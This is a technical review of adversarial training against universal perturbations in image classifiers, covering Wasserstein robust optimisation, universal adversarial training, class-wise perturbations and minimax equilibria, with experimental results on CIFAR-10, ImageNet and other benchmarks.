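| Per-input (W∞) | E[e²] + 2cE\|e\| + c² | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| Average budget (W₂) | E[e²] + 2c√E[e²] + c² | 2.25 | 4.98 |

For small budgets, the universal adversary is much weaker than the others, because c² shrinks faster than c. With e = ±1 and c = 0.1, the universal risk is 1.01 and the per-input risk is 1.21. Universal training of a linear model with an intercept amounts to least squares with a penalty of ε²‖w‖₁² on the weights, because the best intercept keeps the mean residual at zero. The per-input version adds the term 2ε‖w‖₁E|e|, which shrinks the weights much more strongly when ε is small. Kuhn and colleagues note that many popular penalties in machine learning have such a robustness interpretation.

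The earlier small-budget formulas for hidden noise give a similar result for general losses, with g now the gradient for one image instead of one noise draw. The universal adversary raises the expected loss by about ε‖E g‖₁ and the per-input adversary by about εE‖g‖₁. For the W₂ ball, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding figure as ε(E[‖g‖₁²])^(1/2). In the regression example, g is −2e·w, and its average is zero because positive and negative residuals cancel. The gradients of an image classifier need not cancel. If the loss rises in the same directions for many images, as the geometric account of universal perturbations suggests, E g is far from zero and a single δ raises the expected loss substantially.

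### Replacing the budget with a penalty

The best-known attempt to train neural networks by Wasserstein DRO comes from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Solving the problem for a ball of fixed radius is intractable for deep networks, so they let the adversary choose any distribution Q and charge for the distance from D:

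max over Q of { E_Q[L] − γ W_c(Q, D) }

Here W_c is the smallest average cost of moving D onto Q. The cost is usually the squared Euclidean distance, and γ sets its price. A duality theorem turns this search over distributions into a separate problem for each example:

φ(θ; x, y) = max over x′ of { L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² }

The value of the penalised problem is the average of φ over the data. Each training iteration draws an example, runs gradient ascent on x′, and then takes a descent step on θ at the resulting x′.

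The penalty also makes the inner problem easier. If the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient changes at a bounded rate, a large enough γ makes the penalised loss strongly concave in x′, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. Sinha and colleagues proved that under this condition training approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for non-convex problems, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T steps. Networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero) aren't smooth, and finding their worst perturbations is NP-hard, so the researchers used smooth units instead.

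The method also yields a certificate. With high probability over the draw of n training examples, and for every θ and every ρ at once,

worst expected loss over { Q : W_c(Q, D) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ + average of φ over the training set + error term

The error term shrinks as 1/√n but grows with the complexity of the model. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they left it out when they plotted the certificate against measured losses. The bound from the first two terms was almost tight near the perturbation level that the penalty produced in training.

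They tested the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. All the trained networks classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly, and the penalty method had the lowest error under PGD attacks. The concavity condition, which the theory requires, held for 98% of the training images. For small γ, which allows large perturbations, the method becomes a heuristic, and it did worse than the alternatives in their tests with large budgets.

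This limitation has turned out to be serious. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, point out that it is hard to compute how large γ must be for a realistic network. Bounds on a related, simpler constant reach about a million for the standard network AlexNet. A γ that large keeps the perturbed images so close to the originals that the adversarial risk nearly equals the clean risk. Useful values of γ are far smaller and make the inner problem non-concave.

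Part of the guarantee does apply to universal perturbations. With squared Euclidean distance as the transport cost, moving D to D_δ costs ‖δ‖², so a certificate at ρ = ε² covers every universal perturbation of Euclidean length up to ε. The certificate may be very loose, since it also covers adversaries who tailor the perturbation to each image and perturb some images more than others. In the regression table, it would have to allow for a loss of 2.25, although the universal adversary can cause a loss of only 1.25. The choice of norm makes this worse. A perturbation that changes each of MNIST's 784 pixels by ε has a Euclidean length of 28ε, so a certificate against the usual ℓ∞ budget needs ρ = 784ε².

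The duality theorem doesn't apply to universal perturbations. It splits the problem into one maximisation per example because the transport cost is an average of separate costs. A universal perturbation must move every input by the same δ, so the examples can't be maximised separately.

### Building shared structure into the cost

Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Group-Structured Adversarial Training*, dealt with this by having the adversary transport groups of m examples, with a cost defined on the whole group. For universal perturbations, the cost is infinite unless every example in the group moves by the same vector, in which case it is proportional to the total squared length of the perturbations. Other versions of the cost favour perturbations that change the same few features in every example, or that all lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

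Their duality theorem splits the problem by groups instead of examples. For each random group, the adversary finds the one perturbation that maximises the group's average loss minus the cost. This adversary is slightly stronger than the universal one, because δ can depend on which examples are in the group. The experiments used groups of 200, large enough that the difference may be small. The accompanying algorithm alternates between raising the loss and pulling the perturbations back towards the required structure. Farnia and colleagues proved that it converges to a stationary point, again if the loss is smooth and the penalty is large enough to outweigh its curvature.

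On MNIST, the network trained with the universal cost kept 97.6% accuracy under a universal attack, compared with 96.8% for ordinary PGD training. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 75.2% and 74.5%. The attack's Euclidean budget was 5% of the average length of an image vector. The 0.7-point gain on CIFAR-10 is modest, since sampling error is about 0.4 points for an accuracy near 75% on 10,000 test images. The exact structure seems to matter less here than in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, where universal training beat PGD training by almost six points. The two experiments differ in network, norm and budget, so the reason for the discrepancy isn't clear.

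The biological applications are perhaps a better reason to want this method. When laboratories process samples in batches, each batch tends to have its own offset, roughly the same vector added to every sample, which acts as a universal perturbation even though no attacker chose it. Farnia and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish five cancers from the activity of 20,351 genes in 800 patients, using the low-dimensional cost because different batches have different offsets. Accuracy on unmodified test data was 84.33%, the same as with normal training, and the network resisted low-dimensional attacks better than PGD-trained networks did. These attacks came from an optimiser, and the team didn't test whether the benefit extends to real batch effects in other datasets, though they expected it to.

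They also used the method to choose features. In a dataset of 1,600 people, they took the 100 genetic features that the sparse adversary attacked most and trained a new network on those alone to predict each person's continent of origin. The network was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.0% using 107 features chosen by the lasso, a standard method for linear models.

### Affine shifts across devices

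In federated learning, many devices train a common model without sending their data to a central server. Photographs from one phone may share a distortion, such as a colour cast or low contrast, that differs from phone to phone. Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, model the distortion on device i as an affine map, which sends each input x to Λⁱx + δⁱ. With n devices that hold m examples each, their objective is

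min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over (Λⁱ, δⁱ) of (1/m) Σⱼ L(θ, Λⁱxⱼⁱ + δⁱ, yⱼⁱ)

with ‖Λⁱ − I‖_F ≤ ε₁ and ‖δⁱ‖₂ ≤ ε₂. Here I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With one device and Λ fixed at I, this is the universal objective on the training data.

The matrix gives the adversary much more power, because the change to an input now depends on the input. In the sign-classifier example, multiplying every input by −0.5 sends the positives to −0.5 and the negatives to +0.5, so a single affine map does what would otherwise require an adversary that perturbs each input separately.

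In practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues replace the two limits with the penalty λ‖Λⁱ − I‖_F² + λ‖δⁱ‖². Each device takes one gradient step on its own map to raise the penalised loss and another on its copy of the model to lower it, and the server averages the copies every τ steps. They proved two convergence results, both of which assume that the objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in the adversary's variables, meaning that the gradient is large wherever the value is far from its maximum. If the condition also holds for the model's parameters, the algorithm approaches the minimax value at an exponential rate, up to a remainder that depends on the step sizes. Otherwise, it finds an approximately stationary point. Real networks may not satisfy the condition in either set of variables.

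A further theorem connects the method to Wasserstein DRO. If the data's mean square is at most λ in every direction, the cost of transporting the data onto its affine image is at most max(λ, 1) times (‖Λ − I‖_F² + ‖δ‖²). Replacing the true transport cost with this upper bound over-penalises the adversary, so the training objective is a lower bound on the corresponding Wasserstein objective. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee robustness even to the affine perturbations in a Wasserstein ball, let alone to the whole ball.

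The team split CIFAR-10 across ten simulated devices and attacked the trained networks with the worst affine shifts they could find. Their method improved on standard federated learning by as much as 54%, usually beat per-input adversarial training, and was four times as fast as the PGD version. It also matched per-input adversarial training in almost all the tests with per-input attacks. The theory doesn't predict this, but the matrix term, which lets perturbations vary with the input, may partly explain it.

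### What recent Wasserstein training protects against

*A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) showed that PGD training and its main variants are special cases of Wasserstein DRO for suitable transport costs. Later work has mostly considered adversaries stronger than the per-input one.

Bai and colleagues train against the W₂ ball. They took five networks that already resisted per-input attacks and trained them for up to 20 more passes through CIFAR-10. Their attack estimates how steep the loss is across the whole dataset and perturbs images more where it is steeper. It does not perturb images that are already misclassified, since that would waste some of the budget. With a budget of 8, one of the networks had 57.1% accuracy against per-input attacks and 43.0% against the W₂ attack. The extra training raised these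 to 60.0% and 50.5%. W₂ accuracy improved by 1 to 10 points across the five networks, but per-input accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points in the three that were originally trained with large additional datasets.

A universal attacker has to use the same amount of budget on every image, so it can't move budget from one image to another. This training therefore adds protection against something that universal perturbations can't do.

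*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test data starts to fall as training continues. Its adversary first moves the data within a Wasserstein ball and then reweights the examples, with a limit γ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). On CIFAR-10, the method reduced this decline but did not raise the best accuracy. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from a best of 52.0% to 48.6% by the end of training, compared with a fall from 52.9% to 45.2% with ordinary PGD training.

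Their main theorem bounds the per-input risk on the true distribution, with high probability, by the training loss for a slightly larger budget. The universal risk can't exceed the per-input risk, so the bound applies to it as well. But the bound is probably uninformative at the settings used in the experiments. It is informative only if γ exceeds m·log(4/κ)/n, where n is the number of training images and m is the number of balls of radius κ needed to cover all possible images. If the increase in budget is about 8 on the pixel scale, κ is at most about 0.016 when pixels run from 0 to 1. Almost any two different photographs differ by more than 2κ in some pixel, so each training image needs its own ball and m is at least about n. γ would then have to be above 5, but the experiments used 0.1. Liu and colleagues argue that images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, but this doesn't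 reduce m below the number of well-separated images.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried to solve the penalised problem better without making γ large. They observed that attacking each image separately can waste part of the adversary's transport budget. If an attack moves two images to two destinations, exchanging the destinations gives the same perturbed distribution, so the original assignment is wasteful whenever the exchange shortens the total squared distance. One of their methods lets images in a batch adopt each other's destinations, and another generates all the perturbations with a network whose form rules out such waste. A translation also avoids this waste, but it is rarely the most damaging way to move the data.

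On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the network-based method kept 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.3% for ordinary per-input training and 48.9% for separate ascent on each image in the style of Sinha and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 91.4% compared with about 90% for the other two. The method took about six times as much computation as ordinary per-input training. These attacks, like those in Liu and colleagues' experiments, perturb each image separately, so the results don't show whether the new methods beat universal training at resisting universal perturbations.

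A statistical argument for Wasserstein DRO also fails for universal perturbations. Liu and colleagues prove their theorem by showing that the true distribution D probably lies inside the ambiguity set around the training data, in which case the worst-case training loss is at least the true expected loss. The set of translations of the training data doesn't contain D, because a shifted copy of n images is still a distribution on n images. Universal training therefore needs a separate argument that robustness extends to new data. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove such a bound for shared affine shifts, in which the gap between training and true error shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of examples per device. The bound assumes smooth activation functions and a penalty λ larger than the network's curvature, so it too applies only when the adversary is weak.

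## How can a model be trained with one perturbation that is updated as it learns?

Universal adversarial training (UAT), the method of Shafahi and colleagues, keeps one perturbation δ throughout training and updates it once per batch. The search for the worst perturbation continues as the model trains, instead of restarting whenever the parameters θ change. This takes little compute, but the model trains on a δ that has had only one gradient step since the last batch, not on the true worst δ.

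### The algorithm step by step

Each batch of images goes through four steps:

1. Add the current δ to every image, and compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to θ.
2. Update the parameters by gradient descent with momentum: v ← μv − ∇_θL, then θ ← θ + τv. Here τ is the learning rate, and v is a running direction that keeps a fraction μ of its previous value.
3. With the new θ, compute the gradient of the average loss on the same perturbed images with respect to δ, and set δ ← δ + ε · sign(∇_δL).
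4. Project δ back into the budget, so that every entry lies between −ε and ε.

The parameter update is the same as in ordinary training, except that the images are perturbed. Every image contains the same δ, so the gradient with respect to δ is the average of the images' pixel gradients. The update increases an entry of δ if brightening the corresponding pixel raises the average loss over the batch, and decreases it if brightening lowers that loss.

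Suppose an image has three pixels, and the budget and step size are both 8. If δ is (8, 8, −8) and the average gradient is (0.02, −0.001, −0.5), the signs are (+, −, −), so the step gives (16, 0, −16) and the projection gives (8, 0, −8). The middle pixel moved by 8 although its gradient was tiny, and another negative sign on the next batch would take it to −8. Because the step equals the budget, a δ that starts at zero only has entries of −8, 0 and 8, and any entry can go from one limit to the other in two batches.

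UAT updates a single δ as the model learns, instead of running an inner loop to find the worst δ before each parameter update. One update changes the model only slightly, so a δ that did a lot of damage to the old model should still damage the new one. A universal perturbation also works on most images, so it carries over from one batch to the next and its improvements accumulate. A per-input method would have to store a perturbation for every training image to reuse them in this way.

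Shafahi and colleagues also tried plain gradient steps for δ, as well as Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry's step according to the size of its recent gradients. They first used each rule to attack a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 and the same nominal step size. Plain gradient ascent left the network with 42.6% accuracy, compared with 13.8% for sign steps and 13.3% for Adam. During training, accuracy looked the same before and after each plain gradient step on δ, so the updates were barely strengthening the attack, and the finished model was relatively easy to attack. Sign steps produced the largest drop in accuracy at each update.

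### Both gradients from one backward pass

The alternating algorithm above takes about twice the computation of normal training because it updates θ before it computes the gradient for δ, so it has to run the network forwards and backwards again. Backpropagation already works backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to find the gradient for θ, and it could continue to the pixels to find the gradient for δ with almost no extra computation.

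The simultaneous version computes both gradients at the old θ in a single backward pass, then updates θ and δ together. Shafahi and colleagues say this adds almost no computation. They expected the order of the updates to matter little, because a universal perturbation depends only weakly on which images are in a batch.

The simultaneous version updates δ using parameters that are one update out of date by the time the next batch arrives. The two versions are otherwise the same, so comparing their results gives a rough measure of how much a small delay matters.

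### Capping the loss

With uncapped cross-entropy, one badly misclassified image can dominate the average loss, as in the earlier ten-image example. Such an image also has a disproportionate effect on every gradient step, because an image's influence on the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. This influence is close to its maximum when the model is badly wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right.

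Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a batch contains four images. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 on image A and 0.8 on each of B, C and D. Raising a certain pixel would hurt the model on A and help it equally on the other three. Image A pulls the pixel up with a force of 0.999, while B, C and D together pull it down with a force of 0.6 (0.2 each), so the adversary raises the pixel. This makes one wrong answer more wrong and three right answers safer, and the next step will probably do the same because A's pull never fades.

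The remedy is to cap each image's loss L at β, replacing it with min(L, β). Image A has a loss of 6.9, so with a cap of 5, its capped loss stays at 5 when the pixel changes slightly, and its gradient is zero. Only B, C and D still contribute to the gradient, so the pixel moves down, towards a value that fools the model on those three images.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the cap by attacking Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, with perturbations built from five random subsets of the training data. The attack was more successful with β = 9 than with no cap. This cap is loose, taking effect only when the probability of the correct label falls below about 0.0001. Mummadi and colleagues chose a cap that takes effect much sooner, at a probability of 0.2.

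The cap should apply only to the adversary. If it also applied to the parameter update, the model would get no gradient from the images it classifies worst and couldn't learn to classify them correctly. The simultaneous version can still limit the cap to the adversary, because the backward pass produces a separate pixel gradient for each image and the algorithm can leave out images whose loss exceeds the cap when it averages the gradients for δ.

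With the cap, stochastic gradient ascent is a much stronger and faster attack than the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Given the same 5,000 ImageNet images, ten passes through them and a budget of 10, it reduced Inception-V1's accuracy on new images from 69.7% to 19.8%, while the original algorithm reduced it only to 40.7%. It took 482 seconds, compared with 9,856 for the original algorithm.

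### Results on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the Adam and simultaneous versions of UAT in their CIFAR-10 comparison of normal, PGD and universal training at budget 8. They built a universal perturbation against each trained network from 5,000 training images, then measured the network's accuracy on the test images with that perturbation added.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
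|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-input, with PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| UAT, Adam steps on δ | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| UAT, sign steps on δ | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| UAT, sign steps, simultaneous | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Per-input training with FGSM takes about as much computation as the alternating version of UAT, but the resulting model kept only 51.0% accuracy under the universal attack, or 57.0% when each FGSM step began from a random point. The older attack, which is based on the smallest changes that cross a decision boundary, was also weaker against the UAT-trained model, leaving it with 93.3% accuracy.

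The simultaneous version matches the accuracy of PGD training under attack, has six points more clean accuracy, and needs a small fraction of the computation. But it is 5.7 points less robust than the alternating version, a large gap for a change that only makes δ one update older.

### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the team trained AlexNet, an early and fairly small network, with a perturbation budget of 10. Normal training gave 56.4% accuracy on clean images and 3.9% under universal attack. The alternating version of UAT raised accuracy under attack to 42.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 49.5%. The simultaneous version did worse than the alternating one on both measures, with 28.3% under attack and 48.4% on clean images.

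UAT lowered clean accuracy by less than two points on CIFAR-10, but by about seven here. The slightly larger perturbation budget and the increase from ten classes to 1,000 may explain the difference. AlexNet may also have too little capacity to both learn the task and resist δ, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

The paper also gives a result for ResNet-101, a much deeper network, that looks far better. Accuracy "on universal perturbations" is 7.23% for the normally trained network and 74.43% for the universally trained one. The wording suggests that 74.43% is accuracy under attack, but the paper gives no separate clean accuracy, and the number is high enough that it could be accuracy on clean images instead. In the same paper, the still deeper ResNet-152 has a clean accuracy of 76.8% after normal training. If 74.43% were accuracy under attack, UAT and the attack together would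 have lowered ResNet-101's accuracy by only a few points, compared with more than 14 for AlexNet. The AlexNet figures are therefore safer evidence that UAT works on ImageNet.

### What universal training does against per-input attacks

UAT doesn't train against a δ tailored to each image, and most of its protection disappears under such an attack. In the appendix, Shafahi and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD at the same budget of 8. The UAT network kept 17.2% accuracy with sign steps and 2.6% with Adam steps, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network. The normal and FGSM-trained networks fell to 0.0%.

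Some resistance to per-input attacks is still surprising in a network trained on only one perturbation at a time. Two networks can also have nearly the same universal accuracy (91.6% and 91.8% here) but very different per-input accuracy. The larger steps may have exposed the network to more varied perturbations, but the experiments don't establish the reason for its resistance.

The UAT network was more accurate when the attacker had no access to it and computed per-input perturbations on another network. Its accuracy was 90% to 91% when that other network was normal or FGSM-trained, and 70.4% when it was PGD-trained. When the attacker instead computed the perturbations on the UAT network and used them against the PGD-trained network, the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 76.3%.

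The UAT network was the best source of attacks on other networks. Per-input perturbations computed on it reduced the others' accuracy to 35.4% on average, compared with averages of 56.8% to 74.9% for the other source networks. An attacker without access to the target could therefore use UAT to train a better substitute.

### Whether the perturbation keeps up with the weights

Mummadi and colleagues objected that one incrementally updated perturbation may not keep up with changes in the network's weights. If δ lags behind, the model trains against an attack it has already learned to resist, and the training loss is low even though more damaging perturbations exist. Their method, shared adversarial training, avoids the problem by computing new perturbations for every batch.

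The gap between the two versions of UAT supports the objection. Using a δ that was one update older reduced accuracy under attack by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.7 points on AlexNet. Taking several steps on δ per batch might therefore improve even the alternating version, though these comparisons don't test that directly.

Metzen and colleagues ran a harder evaluation of UAT on Tiny ImageNet, using universal perturbations with a budget of 20. Some attacks started from random noise and others from real images scaled down to fit the budget. Some used only smooth, low-frequency patterns, and some restarted from perturbations found at earlier stages of training. They also searched over step sizes and momentum for each model, then reported the lowest accuracy.

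| Training | Clean accuracy | Random-start attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55% | 3% | 3% |
| Per-input, with PGD | 48% | 33% | 21% |
| UAT | 46% | 23% | 17% |
| Meta adversarial training | 48% | 42% | 39% |

UAT does worse than per-input training here, the reverse of the result on CIFAR-10. With patches covering about 14% of the image, the UAT model kept 41% accuracy against attacks that started from random noise but only 9% against attacks that started from pieces of real images. The random-start attack alone would have made the model look fairly robust. This casts some doubt on the 91.8% from CIFAR-10, which comes from a much narrower set of attacks. A proof that no perturbation could lower accuracy further would remove that doubt, but *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) finds that adversarially trained models have low certified accuracy.

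However, the UAT in this comparison updated δ in smaller steps than the original. Metzen and colleagues used steps of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, and say that they did not tune this choice extensively. An entry of δ would need 16 batches to move from −20 to 20, while the original rule, with its step of ε, needs two. If lag is the problem, smaller steps make it worse, so the 17% may understate what the original method can do.

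Their ablations suggest that lag is also not the main problem. When meta adversarial training took one gradient step per image instead of five, its worst accuracy against patches fell from 53% to 45%, still far above UAT's 9%. Starting its collection of 1,000 patches from random noise instead of pieces of images lowered the worst accuracy much more, to 23%.

A single δ can settle into one pattern that fools the model in one way. Training against it then leaves other weaknesses in place, even if δ is updated promptly as the weights change. Metzen and colleagues concluded that one slowly updated perturbation is neither strong enough nor diverse enough. Their results support the claim about diversity more clearly than the claim about strength.

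### One perturbation per class

One way to get more diversity with little extra computation is to keep one perturbation for each class. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* after observing that a universal perturbation damages some classes much more than others. When they attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with a single universal perturbation, accuracy fell for every class except "bird". One explanation is that the perturbation looks like a particular class to the network, so it does little harm to images of that class. When they built a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy on all ten classes fell to around 10% or lower.

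Their training algorithm is the same as UAT except that each training image receives the perturbation for its own label, so CIFAR-10 needs ten perturbations and CIFAR-100 needs a hundred. As in the simultaneous version of UAT, one backward pass computes the gradients for the parameters and all the perturbations. Each perturbation is updated using only images of its class.

A real attacker can't use class-wise perturbations without knowing each input's label. In the earlier chain of risks, the class-wise adversary sees y but not x, so it is at least as strong as the universal adversary and at most as strong as the per-input one. In the sign-classifier example, with a budget of 1.5, knowing the label lets the adversary push every input across zero and cause an error of 1. Training against class-wise perturbations also prevents the adversary from sacrificing one class to do more damage to the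 others, which the average over all classes allows.

Benz and colleagues wrote their own version of UAT because the original code was not available. They tested both methods with a budget of 8. The last two rows use ten classes from ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | UAT: clean | UAT: under attack | Class-wise: clean | Class-wise: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7% | 88.5% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
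| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 66.8% | 70.3% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 76.0% | 71.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 80.2% | 89.2% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet-10, WRN-50 | 89.0% | 81.3% | 91.0% | 90.4% |

Accuracy under attack improves in every row, by 1.4 to 9.1 points, and clean accuracy hardly changes or rises slightly. The gains are smallest on CIFAR-100, perhaps because each perturbation is updated using only about a hundredth of the images in a batch. On CIFAR-10, the improvement is largest for the classes that were most vulnerable after UAT, such as "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog".

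Networks trained this way classify clean test images as well as UAT networks do. Those images carry no perturbation, so the networks can't be relying much on the perturbations to identify classes. They could have learned to recognise the bird perturbation and ignore the bird, because every training image of a bird carries it.

The wide network on CIFAR-10 loses only 0.1 points under attack, and Benz and colleagues call it almost immune. Their attack may be too weak to support that claim. It left a normally trained network of the same type with 20.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the attack by Shafahi and colleagues left a similar network with 9.2%. On the ten ImageNet classes, normally trained networks kept about 49% accuracy. Nobody has reported how class-wise training does against attacks that start from real images, which did the most damage to UAT with patches. The advantage over UAT is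 probably real, since both methods faced the same attack, but the absolute figures may be too high.

Results from class-wise training also make it less clear that lag is harmful. Its perturbations are as out of date as those in the simultaneous version of UAT, yet its networks lost far less accuracy under attack. A small lag may matter less when the model faces several perturbations at once.

### Universal perturbations as a speed-up for per-input training

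Later researchers have reused the running perturbation to make models robust to per-input attacks with less computation than PGD training. They share perturbations across images or models only for this purpose. Neither of the two methods below was tested against a universal attack.

The per-input training that needs the least computation takes a single FGSM step for each image, but it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to stronger attacks suddenly collapses. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the accuracy under AutoAttack of a network trained with FGSM from random starting points peaked at 46.1% and fell to 0.0% by the end of training. Starting the FGSM step from a perturbation that already does some damage helps prevent this. An earlier method stored such a perturbation for every training image, which takes as much memory as the dataset.

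Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, noticed that these stored perturbations were already universal in a limited sense, because each had to work on every randomly cropped and flipped version of its image. The researchers therefore tried sharing perturbations across images, using a single one for the whole dataset, one per class, or a collection from which a small auxiliary network selects according to the image's features.

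For each image, the method adds the shared perturbation and computes the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels of the perturbed image. It uses this sign to make the adversarial example on which the model trains. The same sign also updates the shared perturbation through a running average, which smooths out differences between images. An extra term in the loss penalises the model when its outputs for the perturbed image and the adversarial example differ.

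On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, the best network from the single-perturbation version had 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, the same as PGD training. The feature-based version had 49.2% with 50 stored perturbations. Pan and colleagues estimate that the single and class-based versions run about 3.6 times as fast as PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, the feature-based version reached 18.6%, compared with 16.0% for PGD training. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.5%, nearly three points lower than with PGD training and far below the 93.5% of UAT. Sharing a perturbation saves computation, but the model still loses clean accuracy by becoming robust to attacks tailored to each image.

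In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) move the search for perturbations out of the final model's training. They first train a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation, to fool a classifier whose weights they reset at random before every pass through the data. They then freeze the generator and use it to perturb the final model's training images. The generator, which they call a "universal adversarial augmenter", is universal in the sense that it doesn't depend on any one model. It produces a different perturbation for each image.

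On CIFAR-10, combining the generator with two standard kinds of image augmentation gave 92.3% clean accuracy and 48.8% accuracy under PGD after about seven hours of training. PGD training took nearly eleven hours and gave 78.5% clean accuracy and 68.0% under PGD. A faster combination took two hours and reached 33.6% under PGD.

These robustness figures need a stronger test. The PGD-trained network scored 68.0% under PGD but 49.0% under FGSM, although PGD takes repeated FGSM-style steps and should lower accuracy at least as much within the same budget. Either the budgets differed or the PGD attack was weak. Wang and colleagues also found that softening the training labels raised one augmentation method's accuracy under FGSM from 6.4% to 43.5%. A jump that large from a change of labels often means the gradients have become less useful to an attacker, not that the model has become harder to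 fool. Wang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients and might have shown which had happened.

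## Does the game have an equilibrium, and does it help to remember past perturbations?

The saddle-point objective describes a zero-sum game in which a defender chooses the parameters θ to minimise the expected loss and an adversary chooses δ to maximise it. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. If training reached one, no other δ within the budget could increase the model's expected loss. With a single model and a single perturbation there is often no equilibrium, and a defender who trains against only the latest δ can cycle instead of converging. One classical remedy is to train against all the past perturbations together.

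### Why the order of moves matters

In the min-max problem, the defender commits to θ and the adversary then picks the worst δ for it. The max-min problem reverses the order:

max over δ of min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The defender does at least as well moving second as moving first, so max-min is never higher than min-max. For universal perturbations it can be much lower, because a defender who knew δ in advance could subtract it from every input. A network whose first layer computes Wx + b can do this by replacing b with b − Wδ, since W(x + δ) + b − Wδ = Wx + b. (A convolutional layer shares its biases across the image, so it would need a separate subtraction step.) For models that can do this, max-min is the lowest achievable clean risk, whatever the perturbation budget. Subtraction can't undo a patch, because a patch replaces the pixels beneath it.

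A single model and a single additive perturbation can be in equilibrium only if max-min equals min-max, which requires a model that resists every δ in the budget without any increase in clean risk. Clean accuracy fell in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, which suggests that robustness does reduce clean accuracy in practice.

### A game in which pure strategies cycle

This example reuses the earlier sign-classifier data, with three quarters of the inputs at +1 (labelled positive) and one quarter at −1 (labelled negative). The defender chooses between thresholds of −0.6 and +0.6, and the adversary chooses between δ = −1 and δ = +1. The table gives the error rates.

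| | δ = −1 | δ = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold −0.6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Threshold +0.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the defender uses −0.6, the adversary's best response is +1. The defender then does best to switch to +0.6, after which the adversary switches to −1 and the defender returns to −0.6. No cell is stable, since the min-max is 0.25 and the max-min is 0.

Now let both sides randomise, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy. If the defender uses −0.6 with probability p, the expected error is 0.75(1 − p) against δ = −1 and 0.25p against δ = +1. Both equal 3/16 when p = 3/4. This is the same mix as in the earlier random threshold example. If the adversary plays δ = −1 with probability q, the two thresholds have expected errors of 0.25(1 − q) and 0.75q, which both equal 3/16 when q = 1/4. Neither side can gain by deviating from these mixes, so the value of the game is 3/16.

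The value stays the same if the defender may use any classifier. Under the adversary's mix, a positive input lands on x = 0 with probability 3/4 × 1/4 and a negative one with probability 1/4 × 3/4, so either label for that point is wrong with probability 3/16.

An adversary who moves second gains nothing from randomising δ, as the discussion of independent noise showed. Here randomising matters because a defender who knows the adversary's strategy could subtract a fixed δ.

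### What the minimax theorem needs

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that max-min equals min-max in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, provided both sides may randomise. Versions for continuous choices typically need convex sets of choices, at least one of them closed and bounded, and a payoff that is convex in the minimiser's variable and concave in the maximiser's. The perturbations δ within the budget form a convex, closed and bounded set, but a neural network's loss is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ. Even a linear classifier's cross-entropy loss is convex in δ rather than concave.

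Randomising repairs this, because an expected loss is linear in the probabilities. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that max-min equals min-max for a per-input adversary when the defender can randomise over classifiers. The theorem requires a bounded loss, which rules out plain cross-entropy but allows the capped version. The same argument should cover a universal adversary who draws δ at random, because the mixtures of shifted copies of D also form a convex, compact set.

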